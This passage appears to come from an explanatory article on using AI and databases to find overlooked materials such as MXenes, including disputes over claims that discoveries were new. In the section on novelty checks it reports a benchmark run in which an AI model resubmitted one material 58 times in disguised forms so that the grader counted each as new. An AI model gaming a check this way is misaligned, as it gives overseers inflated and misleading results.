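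Electronics is the most plausible of the three, because it needs band gaps and could make use of magnetism. The preprint suggests transistors, solar cells and spin filters. A gap of 2.09 eV is rather wide for an ordinary solar cell, which works best at around 1.3 or 1.4 eV, so the Ningbo chlorides and bromides may suit solar cells better than Linköping's fluorides. Magnetic devices would need more expensive cooling than liquid nitrogen, because even the highest Curie temperature the Ningbo group reports, 60 K, is below nitrogen's boiling point of 77 K.

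## What the study shows about using AI on old scientific records

In Linköping University's announcement, Rosén says that researchers sometimes "reinvent the wheel" because the literature contains so much they don't know about. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues call their search a general strategy that others could use on many classes of materials, though the preprint applies it only to MXenes.

Programs can use old records in three main ways. The Linköping team reclassified crystal structures already in databases, which can turn up compounds that certainly exist. Other researchers search papers for connections the original authors never made, which usually gives them a hypothesis to test. Researchers also use data on known compounds to predict ones that nobody has made, though chemists may not be able to make them.

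### Connections between papers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two groups of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One group reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. The other reported that fish oil thins the blood and makes platelets clump less. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it did help some. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge" and later linked magnesium with migraine in the same way.

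If some papers connect A with B, and others connect B with C, then A may be connected with C. The overlooked carbide halides fit this pattern. German chemists connected Gd2CBr2 with sheets of gadolinium and carbon in 1985, and MXene researchers later connected sheets of metal carbide with batteries and electronics. But almost any two subjects share some B, such as "metal" or "layer", so a program that searches this way finds far more connections than anyone can test, and a person has to pick out the interesting ones.

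In 2019, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory applied another approach, word embedding, to 3.3 million abstracts about materials. Their program gave every word, including every chemical formula, a list of 200 numbers (a vector) and adjusted the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts had similar vectors. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v, or u·v / (|u||v|). It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

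The researchers ranked compounds by their similarity to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a temperature difference into electricity. Some compounds near the top had never appeared in a paper on the subject. To test the method, they trained the program only on abstracts from before a certain year. Compounds in its top 50 were about eight times as likely as other unstudied compounds to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years.

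That result shows that the program could predict what researchers would study, which is not quite the same as predicting what would work well. The program ignored the order of the elements in a formula, which would have helped with MXenes because it would have treated Zr2Cl2C and Zr2CCl2 as the same compound. However, a word that appears in only a few abstracts gets an unreliable vector, and most of the carbide halides were probably too obscure to get a good one.

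Unlike word embeddings, language models can follow an argument from one paper to another. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) reports that several "AI scientists", programs that propose hypotheses and experiments, have produced findings that laboratories confirmed, but describes the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as often still anecdotal. Mathematics has moved faster because a program can check a candidate solution almost at once and at little cost, while each biological test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

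Recognising an old compound as a MXene is closer to the mathematical case. Once a program suggests Gd2CBr2, a chemist can check the published structure within minutes to see whether the atoms are in the right order. A language model with access to the old papers might therefore do this job well, since chemists could quickly rule out its wrong suggestions.

Using an old paper to make the compound is harder. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, a July 2026 study of recipes for inorganic compounds, notes that the literature often leaves out critical factors, and that in some cases nobody may know them.

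### Crystals that might split into sheets

Researchers were searching databases for two-dimensional materials well before the Linköping study. *Novel two-dimensional materials from high-throughput computational exfoliation of experimentally known compounds* (2016) started with 108,423 known compounds, used the distances and bonds between atoms to pick out 5,619 that looked layered, and ended with 1,844 that should separate into sheets. An earlier scan of the ICSD had found 92.

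Gd2CBr2 has the kind of wide gap that such a search is meant to detect, so some of the overlooked MXenes may already have been on lists of layered crystals. The Linköping search identified which layered crystals are metal carbides with halogens on their faces, which a MXene researcher couldn't learn from such a list.

In *High-Throughput Prediction of Exfoliable Non-van der Waals Materials from a Universal Potential*, Barnowsky, Timm and Friedrich (2025) searched for sheets in crystals that have no weakly bonded layers. The Dresden team took these crystals from a collection of calculated structures based on ICSD records of measured ones. The study has since appeared in *Nature Communications*, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Search of 24,000 Crystals Reveals Thousands of New Possibilities* (2026).

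Without a gap to look for, the program has to judge which bonds would break first. It estimates the energy of each bond from the two elements involved and the distance r between the atoms:

V(r) = D(1 − e^(α(r₀ − r)))² + Ce^(−γr)/r

The first term describes covalent and metallic bonds, and the second describes ionic ones. The team used DFT results to fit the five constants (D, α, r₀, C and γ) separately for each of 1,540 pairs of elements. One version of the search then deletes the weakest bonds until only sheets remain, while another looks for the plane that takes the least energy to cut along.

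A sheet also has to survive being separated from the crystal, so the team calculated R, the energy needed to break up the sheet divided by the energy needed to pull it out. At R = 1.5, breaking up the sheet takes 50 per cent more energy than pulling it out.

The search gave 44,030 possible surfaces and sheets from 24,566 crystals. Of these, 17,897 would have the same composition as the parent crystal, and 2,531 of those had an R above 1.5. The team then examined the 2,531 with DFT:

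| Test | Share that passed |
| --- | --- |
| Easier to separate than hematene, an iron oxide sheet that chemists have made | 85.9% |
| Within 0.1 eV per atom of the convex hull as a single sheet | 49.0% |
| No significant imaginary vibrations | 64.4% |

If the last two properties were unrelated, about 800 candidates would have both.

The Dresden team tested its method on 29 crystals that experimenters had already split into sheets, and it identified the right sheet in 23 of them. This is a useful check, but all 29 crystals were known to split, so it can't show how often the method would recommend a crystal that doesn't. According to SciTechDaily, chemists still have to find out by experiment which of the sheets they can make.

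The Dresden and Linköping searches covered almost opposite kinds of material. The Dresden team would have excluded a true stack such as Gd2CBr2, but probably not the oxysulfides or the fluorides, in which bonds cross the gap. Barnowsky and colleagues' program could therefore help show where an oxysulfide would split. If it deleted the bonds of La2O2S from weakest to strongest, the remaining sheets would either have sulfur in the middle, as the Linköping team assumes, or be slabs of lanthanum and oxygen.

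### Predicting compounds that nobody has made

Both searches started with crystals that mostly exist. Predictions of new compounds are far more numerous, but few have led to a real material. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME project announced about 381,000 new crystals that should be stable, and other researchers had independently made 736 of its predicted structures. That is about 0.2 per cent, but nobody had tried to make most of the others, so it isn't a success rate. *Beyond Structure* (2026) cites a figure of 2 per cent for more than 50,000 hypothetical compounds from DFT surveys.

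Measuring a success rate requires testing a list of predictions and reporting the failures as well. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) did this at the University of Florida in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They tried to make 34 three-element compounds from the Materials Project, OQMD and Alexandria databases, which listed them all as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and examined the products with X-ray diffraction.

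Only three of the 34 (GdPt2Ge, TiPt5Si and ZrPt5Si) were new compounds with a predicted structure. A fourth, YCoSi3, had a new structure that differed from the predicted one, and a 1974 paper had already listed its composition. In ten cases the product was a disordered version of the predicted structure, in which two or more elements shared positions that were separate in the calculation. Eleven targets gave mixtures of other compounds.

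Di Gianluca and colleagues compare this with earlier tests by groups led by Gautier, Narayan and Prein.

| Test | Compounds attempted | New compounds made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Florida, three databases | 34 | 3 |
| Gautier, one chemical family | 16 | 15 |
| Narayan, sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 |
| Prein, database targets | 16 | 1 of the 7 made |

Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that Gautier's group may have done so much better than the rest because it stayed within a family of compounds whose chemistry is well understood. The compounds all had the formula ABX and 18 valence electrons, and the group worked out their likely structures by analogy with known members of the family.

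The best argument for the Linköping team's approach is that old papers had already shown that gadolinium and holmium form M2CF2. Terbium lies between them in the lanthanide series, so trying it was much more likely to work than trying a compound picked from a database by its energy alone. But the preprint's main text reports 17 compounds made and mentions no failed attempts, so it gives no success rate to compare with the others.

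An earlier prediction about MXenes shows how the choice of candidates can exclude a whole family. In *Prediction of Synthesis of 2D Metal Carbides and Nitrides (MXenes)*, Frey, Wang and colleagues trained decision trees in 2019 to estimate which unmade MXenes chemists could make, and picked out 18. Their 66 candidates combined 11 transition metals with carbon or nitrogen in sheets of three thicknesses. The candidates included no lanthanides or terminations, so Gd2CCl2 could not have been among the 18, although chemists had made it 25 years earlier.

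Language models can also propose new compounds, but they have had trouble explaining how to make them. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven models proposed over 500 computer-chip materials that passed the computational tests, but only one of those materials came with a recipe that the graders found plausible. Old papers have an advantage because even their incomplete recipes worked at least once.

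### Known things announced as new

AI can lead more researchers to repeat old discoveries unknowingly, because it produces candidate materials faster than people can check whether they have been reported before. The best-known case is the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, California, that chooses recipes, mixes and heats powders, and analyses the products without human help.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) originally reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that their autonomous laboratory had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project and a similar database from Google DeepMind. The paper's first title ended with "accelerated synthesis of novel materials".

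Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. For example, a database might predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate positions, while the known compound has them mixed at random over the same positions. A program that compares only ordered structures would find no match and report a new material. Earlier papers had described most of the remaining compounds in the predicted form.

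The A-Lab team later published an *Author Correction*, in which they explained that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. When they reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive. They also replaced "novel" in the title with "inorganic".

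The corrected paper still counts a disordered version of a target as a success, because DFT can't represent atoms that share a position. This is a reasonable test of whether a robot can make its targets, and the A-Lab did well on it. It made 36 compounds, 30 of them with recipes based on published syntheses, although only 30 per cent of its 353 recipes worked. The claim to have discovered dozens of new materials did not hold up. Yet one online copy of the corrected paper still has a summary crediting the laboratory with 41 novel compounds, which a program that mines the literature could easily pick up.

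A shorter dispute in November 2026 followed the same course. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site*, reports that Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google, used AI agents to search NASA's airborne laser scans of the Mexican jungle. Less than 72 hours after having the idea, Miotti announced a Maya site that apparently nobody had reported. The archaeologist Sarah Parcak soon pointed out that a team directed by Francisco Estrada-Belli of Tulane University had already published it. Miotti accepted this and said the agents had missed the site in their literature search. According to Parcak, the Mexican government's database didn't include it either.

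### What a check of novelty needs

In both disputes, a missing record led someone to think a discovery was new. Anyone claiming novelty should therefore specify what the discovery is new to, such as a program's training data, a database, a research field or science as a whole. The A-Lab's compounds were new to its program's training data, but many readers took the paper to mean that they were new to science.

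For a crystal, the check also has to look for disordered versions and for the same structure described in another way. The novelty check in Material Discovery Bench missed structures that were described in another way. On one run, the model Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating blocks, and the program accepted each submission as new. Reducing every crystal to its smallest repeating block before comparing, as StructureMatcher does, should have exposed the duplicates.

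Databases can't replace a search of the literature. Di Gianluca and colleagues used database records to exclude compounds that had already been reported, but a later, more thorough search found papers on four of their 34 targets. One of these, YSnCu, was in the ICSD, but the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical". In the Linköping search, 17 of 237 untagged compounds had already been made. The two selections are too different to compare closely, but together they suggest that roughly one in ten untagged compounds has already been made.

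It also helps to ask a specialist in the older field before making an announcement. Parcak recognised the Maya site at once, and a solid-state chemist who had worked on metal-rich halides would probably have recognised Gd2CBr2 just as quickly. AI agents can extend a literature search, but the Maya case shows that a search can find nothing even when the right paper exists.

By these standards, the 11 new MXenes have a stronger claim to novelty than the A-Lab's compounds. Disorder is less likely to undermine that claim, because a metal, carbon and a halogen are too different in size and charge to swap places easily. The most likely form of disorder is missing carbon, as in the old yttrium bromide. The remaining risk is that an old paper reported one of the compounds but wrote its formula differently. Three elements can appear in six orders, and chemists sometimes halve all the numbers, so each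 formula has 12 likely spellings. Searching for all 132 spellings would take an afternoon.

The claim that nobody had recognised the 38 overlooked compounds as MXenes also needs checking, and is harder to check. Searching for each formula isn't enough, because someone may have discussed the whole group without listing every member. The preprint still lists the Ningbo group's chlorides as unrecognised, which shows how easily such a claim can be wrong.

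### What the Linköping search could and couldn't find

The search could find only compounds entered in one of two databases as a complete structure with the 2:1:2 formula, not those known only from their composition or a written description. It also depended on people's reading for about a third of the final 50.

Even within its own rules, the search appears to have missed at least one real compound, the plutonium oxysulfide in Zachariasen's 1949 paper. Plutonium was on the list of permitted metals. The preprint cites the paper, which has Pu2O2S in its title, so reading the titles of the cited papers would have been enough to find the compound. Perhaps neither database had an entry for it, or it scored below the threshold.

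One omission is weak evidence of how many others there are. The team could estimate the number by copying the Dresden group's test on known sheets. Someone who hadn't seen the results would compile a list of suitable compounds from reviews and old papers and count how many of them the search had found. Counting the compounds lost at each step would also show whether the databases, the formula filter or the classifier needed the most work.

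The old records gave the team good leads. They showed which metals and halogens combine, and that such compounds can form directly from simple ingredients without etching. The fast combustion method, however, came from the team's earlier work on MAX phases. No record could show that a compound such as Tm2CF2 exists, so the team had to make a sample and examine it with X-ray diffraction and electron microscopy.

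### Repeating the search for another family

The approach should work best for categories defined after many of their members had already been reported. Chemists had no reason to label a compound a MXene before 2011, so earlier examples went unrecognized. Searching for members of a family that specialists have tracked under one name for a century would turn up far fewer overlooked compounds.

A search also needs a definition that a program can apply to stored data and that matches what the researchers care about. The MXene search fell short here because it tested how the atoms were arranged but not whether bonds joined the sheets. A bond-strength test like the Dresden one could fill that gap. If the definition is a simple pattern, matching structures against a few templates may be enough. A team that trains a classifier should include near misses among the negative examples. It should also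 avoid scoring a compound with trees that were trained on it. Frey and colleagues did so in 2019 by averaging only the other trees.

The next step is to read about the candidates. The Linköping team found about one real compound for every 14 untagged candidates, so a search that left 2,000 candidates would be a great deal of work for people alone. Language models could do much of the first pass, as long as someone opened the papers they cited. The search would also require a laboratory that could remake a few of the old compounds, since old structures may be wrong and old recipes may leave out a crucial step.

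Altermagnets would be a good test. Their magnetic moments cancel out overall, as in an antiferromagnet, but their electrons still have different energies depending on their spin. Physicists introduced the name in 2022, but some altermagnets, such as manganese telluride, were already known as materials for decades. Researchers are already screening databases for them. But an ordinary CIF records only where the atoms are, and whether a crystal is an altermagnet also depends on which way its magnetic moments point. A search would have to rely on the much smaller number of crystals whose magnetic order someone has measured, or on calculations like those that disagree with experiment for the gadolinium MXenes.
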